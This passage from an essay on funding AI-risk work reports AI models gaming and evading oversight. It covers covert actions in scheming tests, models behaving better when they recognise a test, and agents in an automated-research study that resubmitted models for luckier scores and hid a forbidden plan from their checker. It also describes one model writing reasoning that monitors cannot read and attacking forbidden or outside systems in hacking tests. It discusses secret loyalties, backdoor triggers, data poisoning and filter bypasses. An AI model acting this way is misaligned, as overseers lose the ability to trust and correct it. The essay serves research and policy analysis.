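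Large chip sales to China still look riskier than most direct work on AI risks. If the sales have a 45 percent chance of doing as much harm as the good their supporters hope for, only a tenth of the hoped-for gain remains on average. An incident channel with a 5 percent chance of backfiring equally badly keeps nine-tenths of its gain, and an alignment project with a 10 percent chance keeps eight-tenths. These probabilities are guesses, but the gap in risk between chip sales and an incident channel is wider than any likely gap between diplomacy and direct work in general. A donor who fears backfiring should therefore avoid grants that depend on selling chips to China, but has much less reason to avoid diplomacy as a whole.

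## Technical alignment: training against deception and automated research

The comparisons with diplomacy so far have used a hypothetical alignment project that cuts misalignment risk by 1 percent. Nobody can measure such a cut directly, but two experiments show how much researchers can change a model's behaviour once they know which behaviour to target. In one, researchers trained models against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims other than those it appears to serve. In the other, AI agents did the research themselves.

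### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, studied scheming by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Punishing a model whenever testers catch it deceiving them may only teach it to hide the deception better. The researchers instead wrote a short set of principles and trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse openly if it can't comply. OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from principles would apply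 them in new situations.

To check this, other researchers built more than 180 test environments that differed from the training ones. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. In conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, deception fell much less, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why, and it measured the two results differently, so they aren't strictly comparable.

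One possible reason is that models behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers examined this by editing the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added such remarks. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary training to make models more capable led the models to notice tests more often.

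In principle, the model's ability to recognise tests could explain the whole improvement. Suppose a model still acted covertly 13 percent of the time when it thought a situation was real, but never when it recognised a test. If it recognised 97 percent of the tests, its measured rate would be 0.4 percent, the rate found for o3. Recognition probably explains only part of the improvement, since deception also fell by half in the realistic conversations. But the thirtyfold drop in tests doesn't establish that the training made o3 thirty times safer in use.

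### Ten failures and an automated researcher

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can do this kind of work on its own. In their study for Anthropic, agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten alignment failures out of small open-weight models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
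|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
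| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success instead of the user's actual wish |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a second AI system read their code to enforce the rules.

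The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. If a model started at 40 percent on an honesty test and reached 88 percent after training, the method had closed 48 of the 60 missing points, or 80 percent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent, but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore couldn't score well by improving on only the easy tests. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

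According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than learn the tests. When the agents optimised against only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so further progress depends partly on people building a good variety of tests.

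Anthropic also ran a test closer to its own work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But Sonnet was optimising against the same kind of simulated audit that produced those scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The result therefore does not show that 60 hours of automated work can replace nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training.

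### The comparison with 28 human researchers

On seven of the ten failures, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

Anthropic warns against treating this as a direct contest, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high through luck alone. The unseen tests help guard against such luck, but they don't make the contest fair.

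In the deception results, the size of the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic's chart compares the agents' 85 percent with 20 percent for humans, but the human figure is an average across six researchers. The agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion: people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The costs make this attractive. Five agents working for 48 hours test about 150 methods for $960, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips used for training. One researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour, and produces one untested idea.

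The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. In a few cases, an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the system checking it. The reported results include none of these attempts, but the researchers caught them partly by reading the agents' reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable.

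### Better behaved and harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives evidence for both claims.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with very hard hacking tasks and a forbidden shortcut through nearby systems. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden systems 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

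However, Astra often writes shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and it can do much more without writing any reasoning. It also has far more control over what its reasoning says. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. In one case, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered a history question correctly.

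This matters for interpreting the 34 flags, because OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. If, hypothetically, it caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45 percent of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 and 76, and most of the improvement would disappear. There is evidence against so large a drop in the catch rate. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, Astra's actions alone revealed more than Sol's did, and the hacking result doesn't depend on reading Astra's reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly in tests, a strict monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt.

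OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability past some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't made that limit public.

### Why a clean test isn't proof of safety

Researchers can check whether they have fixed a known failure by testing for it again. Showing that no serious failure remains is harder, because they would have to test situations nobody has thought of, on a model that may detect that it is being tested.

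A failure that seemed to be gone in one test of Astra appeared in another, fairly similar test. In OpenAI's own hacking test, the model never attacked the forbidden systems. Britain's AI Security Institute then gave it simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. With a clearer ban on internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so nobody knows whether it would do the same to real targets.

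Even a very large test that finds no failures can miss rare ones. Apollo gave Astra a task in which it could falsify data, explained the harm this would do, and found no falsification in 20,000 runs. By a common statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of runs, or 0.015 percent. At that rate, a model would fail about 1,500 times in ten million similar tasks. This limit also applies outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there, and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

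Similarly, Anthropic's models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, and Anthropic admitted afterwards that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, only after the incidents. Those tests should help to catch the same failure next time.

This is why the impressive percentages don't translate directly into a cut in existential risk. Suppose that failures we can test for well cause 20 percent of misalignment risk, and that new methods remove half of those failures. If misalignment risk is 6 percent, the invented figure used earlier, total risk falls by 0.6 percentage points, and diplomats would have to cut rivalry by 20 percent to match that. If such failures cause only 1 percent of misalignment risk, total risk falls by 0.03 points, and diplomats would match that by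 cutting rivalry by 1 percent. The experiments show that these failures are quite tractable, but not how much of the risk they cause.

An agent can try hundreds of fixes when each takes half an hour to train and test, but Chen and colleagues also worry that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Alignment research would then slow down while capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, continued at the same pace.

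### Where more money would help

Alignment is much less neglected than it was when 80,000 Hours counted about 400 people working on existential risks from AI. In 2025, known organisations employed about 620 full-time technical safety staff. About 90 of them worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and the rest at universities, non-profits, government institutes and smaller companies. The figure for the four large companies is probably far too low, because outsiders can't see how many of their engineers work on safety part of the time. About 490 more people worked on AI policy and other non-technical safety questions. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* uses a broader definition and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI.

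These figures weaken one of the main arguments for direct work. By Clare's estimate, an extra person does 32 times as much good working on AI risk as working on great-power war. With 3,000 people working on AI risk, that falls to about four times as much.

Funding has grown even faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives rough figures for the main donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expected to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Together, the listed donors gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because donors fund one another.

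Only part of this money pays for alignment, since the totals include policy work and work on other risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a narrower figure of $168 million for the funder's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the laboratories' own spending on alignment. FAR.AI, an independent group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is at least seven times the yearly philanthropic spending on American backchannel diplomacy.

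Another $1 million would add less than 0.06 percent to the $1.8 billion. People and good projects now seem scarcer than money, and Coefficient Giving has started a programme to encourage more ambitious projects. A skilled person who starts a new project may therefore contribute more than a donor who adds to an existing budget, especially as automated researchers make routine experiments cheaper.

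Donors could fill some of the remaining gaps. Agents need tests to work against, and the most valuable would cover failures nobody has yet measured. Independent groups are well placed to build them because they don't have a model to sell. But money alone can't lift the three-day limit on Apollo's testing of Astra, because OpenAI controls access. A law guaranteeing outside testers several weeks of access might do more for independent testing than another large grant. Groups that check OpenAI's models also have to consider whether to accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company.

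### Would a hurried developer use it?

An alignment method reduces risk only if developers adopt it, and rivalry could discourage them from adopting methods that take too long. The search that produced the 2,400 examples for Opus 4.8 took two and a half days, or about 1.4 percent of a six-month lead. A developer in a hurry could spare that time, and would often want the result anyway, since customers prefer a model whose reports on its work are accurate. OpenAI, even while competing with Anthropic, already trains its models to apply written principles across many situations.

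How much the methods reduce performance is less certain. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused a clear drop on three tests of ability, but the methods they kept could still have caused a small drop or harmed an ability they didn't measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the improvements don't survive, a developer would have to repeat the safety training later or accept losing them.

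Monitoring costs much more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "significant compute cost" for watching every use of Astra that involves tools, and OpenAI had estimated that its internal monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also accepted delays to Astra in August, though it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. It accepted the expense and the delays only after its agents had attacked another company, so a developer that hasn't had a similar incident may not accept them.

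Readable reasoning may be the hardest safety measure to preserve in a race. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that runs information through the same parts of a model repeatedly. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried more about the precedent, since competitors might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable while its rivals don't could fall behind, so this part of alignment, unlike an inexpensive training method, needs cooperation.

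The formula can include adoption. Suppose that only developers responsible for half of misalignment risk would use a new method. The hypothetical alignment project then lowers total risk by 0.03 points instead of 0.06, and diplomats need only the same proportional cut as alignment researchers to match it, instead of twice as much. Diplomacy could raise adoption, but so could a law or better engineering. If engineers reduced the share of computing needed for monitoring from 20 percent to 2 percent, many more developers would probably use it, whatever happened between Washington and Beijing.

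### Whether the methods reach China

Developers in rival countries can use published alignment methods without any agreement between their governments. Chen and colleagues released their code, and three of the ten failures they studied were in versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They also ran their agents for a week on two larger Chinese models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures simultaneously in each.

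So the methods work on Chinese models and Chinese developers can get them, but that doesn't show that any of those developers use them. A Chinese company would probably have to run the search with a model other than Claude, and that model might find weaker methods. The company would also face its own choice between speed and safety. Still, an alignment researcher who publishes a cheap method may help make Chinese systems safer even while the two governments refuse to talk.

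Monitoring is harder to transfer to other developers. OpenAI can monitor Astra because the company controls or can supervise the computers the model runs on. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models and can't monitor copies running on other people's machines. Users can also retrain these models to remove their safety training. The same is true of open-weight models from American companies, so better relations with China wouldn't solve this problem unless the two countries also agreed on which models to publish.

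## Restricted release of models with dangerous biological and cyber abilities

While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can decide who may use which of its abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a powerful model but kept most customers from using some of its hacking or biology skills. Such restrictions are the main form of direct work against misuse, but they are effective only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

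### How the layers fit together

Protection starts before release, when testers find out what harm people could do with a model. They often test a version with little or no safety training, because refusals would hide the abilities they want to measure.

The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI tested this with hacking requests written to trick its models, and Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The comparison favors Astra because the requests were designed to beat earlier models. But half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra hadn't just learned to refuse attacks it was trained on.

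Filters are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. OpenAI uses a fast one to pick out conversations about biology or hacking and a slower one to judge them. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a biology question to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers it, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

If a filter caught nine in ten of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, about 0.85 percent of all harmful requests would get through. The real figure would be higher if the same trick got past both the refusals and the filter, which is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters. If every attempt had an independent 0.85 percent chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once, or 4 percent if the company closed the account after five attempts. Developers therefore check for suspicious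 patterns across conversations as well as screening single requests. OpenAI also expects that anyone making a biological weapon would need help at many steps, so one harmful answer would rarely be enough.

Verified access lets the company relax some of these limits for people with a good reason to use the restricted abilities. Anthropic releases one model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

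All of this depends on keeping the weights secret, so OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts what can leave its network.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

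OpenAI's own experts provided the strongest evidence that Astra qualified. They asked it to break into a widely used browser without technical guidance. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, then needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the version people use. It also broke into a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

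Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results independently confirm a large jump in ability, but not the Critical label. OpenAI based that label on tests it ran and judged itself, and if it was wrong, it was too cautious.

Astra gives some customers far more help with hacking than others. In one set of tasks, it had to produce a working demonstration that a flaw could be exploited, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with standard access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of hacking requests that went beyond the programme's purpose. Much of the protection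 therefore depends on checking who the customers are and stopping others from taking over their accounts. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

Four private firms tested the safeguards, with more insight into how they worked than an ordinary user has. None found a weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI, which had even more inside information, did find new ways to get help with attacks in its own searches, and says it has dealt with them. The firms' results are therefore reassuring but far from proof that the safeguards work, especially since OpenAI set the criteria and published the findings.

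The limits also inconvenience honest customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A company with strong competitors will want to reduce such interruptions and could loosen its filters too far.

### Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic divides chemical and biological danger into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.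 Organisations whose research these safeguards obstruct can apply for verification, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

Outsiders have less evidence about biological weapons than about Astra's hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among those who tested the model before release. But in the system card's summary, Anthropic cites outside testing to support its conclusion about AI research, not the one about biological weapons. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the one for new biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for the change, but an outside body would be a more credible judge of when a model had crossed the threshold.

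The non-profit SecureBio does check part of the system independently. Its BioTIER test has 542 questions, ranging from harmless biology to topics SecureBio thinks no public model should help with. Before its release, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the questions SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. Astra answered 95.3 percent of the harmless questions, down from 99 percent for Sol.

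SecureBio now repeats the test after release, because the same model can respond differently on different days. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers. Most barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of harmless questions to 57 percent. Its earlier refusals had evidently hindered many biologists without protecting anyone. Such tracking is inexpensive and would also reveal whether a company had quietly made its models refuse less in order to win customers.

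### A trial with 153 novices

Refusal scores don't show whether an answer would have helped anyone in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet.

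Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without AI (6.6 percent) completed all three.

The trial had too few successes to show much about AI's effect on the core sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction and more than a doubling. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36 percent chance of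 detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

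Even a precise result would not have settled how much risk 2026 models pose. The participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and a better model or one with specialised tools might not. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says Fable 5 can beat experts on some biology tasks and could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". Astra also achieved the highest scores SecureBio has so far recorded on a virology test. But models already outperformed experts on some written tests in 2025, and the trial detected little benefit for novices who used them in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The higher scores in 2026 are a reason to repeat the trial, but they don't show how much newer models would help novices in the laboratory.

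The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and whom Anthropic's CB-2 threshold partly covers. But it may overstate what novices could do on their own. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the necessary DNA, so the novices skipped some of the hardest parts of a real project.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, a repeat of the experiment would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times the original total. This would be expensive, but several companies base their release decisions on the answer and could share the cost.

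### What four to seven months buys

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about four months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

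If Astra follows the same pattern, a model with similar hacking skills will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because a lag measured on earlier models may not hold after an unusually large jump. AISI and its American counterpart also found in July that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American ones.

One company's limits provide even this much time only if other companies with similar models also impose limits. If Anthropic offered everyone the hacking help that OpenAI reserves for verified defenders, attackers would use Anthropic's model.

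In cybersecurity, defenders can use the lag to fix flaws. If people with early access found and fixed 10 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month, they would have fixed 34 percent after four months and 52 percent after seven. They would also have a better model than attackers during the lag, which helps because each side's chances depend partly on the other's tools.

Biology is different because once an open-weight model can guide someone through making a known pathogen, giving verified scientists a better model does not take that help away. Scientists could use the better model to develop vaccines and treatments, but testing and manufacturing them usually takes much longer than four months. The delay still reduces the risk somewhat. Suppose the 2 points of misuse risk from the earlier example are spread evenly over ten years, after which better defences end the danger. Starting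 that period four months later would remove about 0.07 points, and starting it seven months later would remove about 0.12. The four-month reduction is close to the 0.06 points from the hypothetical alignment project.

Unlike a single company, diplomacy could get the main open-weight developers to agree to withhold the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities. If this lengthened the lag from four months to a year, the extra eight months would remove another 0.13 points. Official talks are one way to reach such common safeguards, although Congress could regulate American open-weight developers without Beijing's cooperation.

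Technical work on open-weight models may also help. AISI tested protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, and found that the method was effective and selective but might not survive further training by a user. Withholding a specialised biological tool may not work for long either, because AI agents are getting better at rebuilding such tools from published papers. In SecureBio's tests, Astra without its safeguards recreated six of these tools and reached an average of 83 percent of their published performance, up from 69 percent for Sol.

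### Defences that don't depend on the developer

A weapon maker with perfect instructions still needs materials. Many companies make DNA to order, and they can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This can stop someone whether their instructions came from Astra, a downloaded Chinese model or a textbook. Hong and colleagues' trial did not test this stage, because the researchers supplied the DNA to participants.

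Screening is weak because some companies don't do it and those that do can miss dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. AI may make screening harder. On a SecureBio test of evading screening, Astra without its safeguards scored about the same overall as its predecessor, but it gave the first answer to earn full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's reviewers weren't sure that answer would work in practice.

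Legal requirements to screen orders are patchy. Members of an industry group that says it represents about 80 percent of the market have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the American government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and Britain published voluntary guidance. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the American rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it in the United States.

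A mandate on all sellers would also remove a small competitive pressure to skip screening. Sellers mostly pay for screening themselves, so a careful company has higher costs and slower deliveries than a careless one. Non-profits offer free screening software, which lowers the cost of complying. Nobody seems to publish total spending on this work, but the specialist groups are small enough that $1 million, or about five salaries for a year, could make a visible difference.

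Patching software also protects against attackers whatever model they use, and it gets far more funding. The main American civilian cybersecurity agency had a budget of about $3 billion in 2025, although it lost roughly a third of its staff that year, and software companies spend heavily on securing their own products. OpenAI plans to subsidise defenders' access to its most advanced hacking tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The volunteers who maintain free software that large companies depend on probably have the least funding.

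Finding flaws faster helps only if people install the fixes. Hospitals and power companies often can't shut down a system to update it, and under guidance quoted by Pinsent Masons, operators in that position should add other protections and check that they work. A 2021 directive set deadlines for American federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already using, but it didn't cover private companies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as passed in 2024, requires manufacturers to report such flaws from September 2026 and, from December 2027, to provide security updates for most products with digital parts.

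DNA screening looks like the better choice for a small donor, because it is less crowded and a specific law is achievable. Suppose engineered pathogens account for 1.5 of the 2 points of misuse risk, and universal screening would prevent a tenth of those catastrophes. That would remove 0.15 points, about twice as much as a four-month delay, and diplomats would have to cut rivalry by 5 percent to match it. A campaign that raised the chance of universal screening by 10 percentage points would remove a tenth of that in expectation, or 0.015 points. Universal screening would eventually have to include Chinese sellers, but an American or European mandate could start without them. It would protect people even if the next dangerous model came from a company that had never promised to restrict its models.

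## Measures against AI-enabled seizures of power

When a company keeps a model's most dangerous abilities from the public, its own leaders can still use them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is probably the most detailed account of how these leaders, or heads of government, could use AI to take over a country. Davidson and his colleagues think a very small group, perhaps even one person, could do it, and that established democracies are at risk too.

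Coups have so far needed many helpers. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out, but the soldiers didn't, and the lawmakers voted down the decree within hours. If Yoon's troops had been machines trained to obey him, he might have succeeded.

### Three ways to do without helpers

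The simplest way to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of military systems trained to obey a head of state instead of the law. Davidson and colleagues want rules against such unlawful use. Developers would train their models to follow these rules, and governments would adopt them for their own systems.

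Developers can already write rules against helping with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to refuse such help to anyone, including Anthropic. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and some of its specialised models don't fully follow it. A government buying a military AI system would need to put the same duty in the contract.

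It is harder to make a model judge correctly whether an order is lawful. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol claimed that his 2024 martial law decree was constitutional. A model that trusted the president's lawyers would have helped him enforce it, while one that refused every disputed order would be useless in a war. A model could instead stop and consult officials who don't answer to the president, but researchers would first have to show that it reliably recognises when to do so.

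Someone could also secretly build a loyalty into a model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone deliberately gives a model, without disclosing it, to advance a particular actor's interests. For example, the head of an AI company might supply an army with robots that pass every test but later obey him. 80,000 Hours adds that such systems could pass the loyalty on to later models. As a countermeasure, Davidson and colleagues propose auditing models for secret loyalties.

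The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people use the best abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design before anyone else has them. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among several institutions. Anthropic has partly done this with Mythos, which it at first offered only to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks. In June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). But banks aren't responsible for preventing coups, so courts, congressional investigators and outside auditors would be more useful recipients.

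How the institutions share access also matters. Suppose three institutions each have a 10 percent chance of trying to abuse a powerful model. If each can use it alone, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will try, although the others could resist with equally good tools. If all three must approve any dangerous use, the chance that they all approve an abuse is only 0.1 percent, assuming they decide independently. If one president appointed the heads of all three, the chance could be close to 10 percent. A company can set up joint approval now with ordinary access controls, but making the institutions independent is a political problem.

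### What auditors can find

Auditing for hidden loyalties needs the most new research. According to Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train open-weight models to have simple secret loyalties that go undetected in a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only question the model. Questioning works especially badly if the model waits for a narrow trigger. If a model betrays its owner only after reading one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, an auditor who tried a million sequences would have a one in 100 trillion chance of finding the trigger. A model that decides for itself when to act may leave more traces, but it can also choose moments when nobody is watching.

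Auditors are better at finding a model's hidden aims when they can examine its internal workings and training data. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the model's aim was to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, not to serve a person, and Anthropic wasn't trying to defeat an audit.

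Kwon and colleagues also cite a public model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users saw it looking up Elon Musk's posts because it displayed its searches, which a model built to conceal its loyalty presumably wouldn't do. The behaviour also wouldn't meet Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty if nobody at xAI intended it.

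Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build more test models with secret loyalties and measure how well existing defences detect those loyalties. In the meantime, companies can make loyalties harder to plant. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who creates a loyalty by tampering with training data. A company could log every change to that data and require a second person to approve it, as banks do for large transfers. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of internal security quite tractable. A chief executive could still get around the approval rule by firing the second person, so outside auditors should see the logs too.

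### What Illinois, California and the White House did

Three American measures from 2026 could help to prevent a coup, although all of them deal mainly with general safety.

| Measure | AI workers loyal to a leader | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Covers developers, not governments | Auditors might look if a company's own rules promise it | Large developers must address risks from internal use | The state's attorney general |
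| California auditor laws | No direct effect | May make auditors more independent | No direct effect | The state, but mainly over auditors |
| White House accord | Covers companies, not governments | Outside evaluators could look | A board committee could restrain managers | Nobody |

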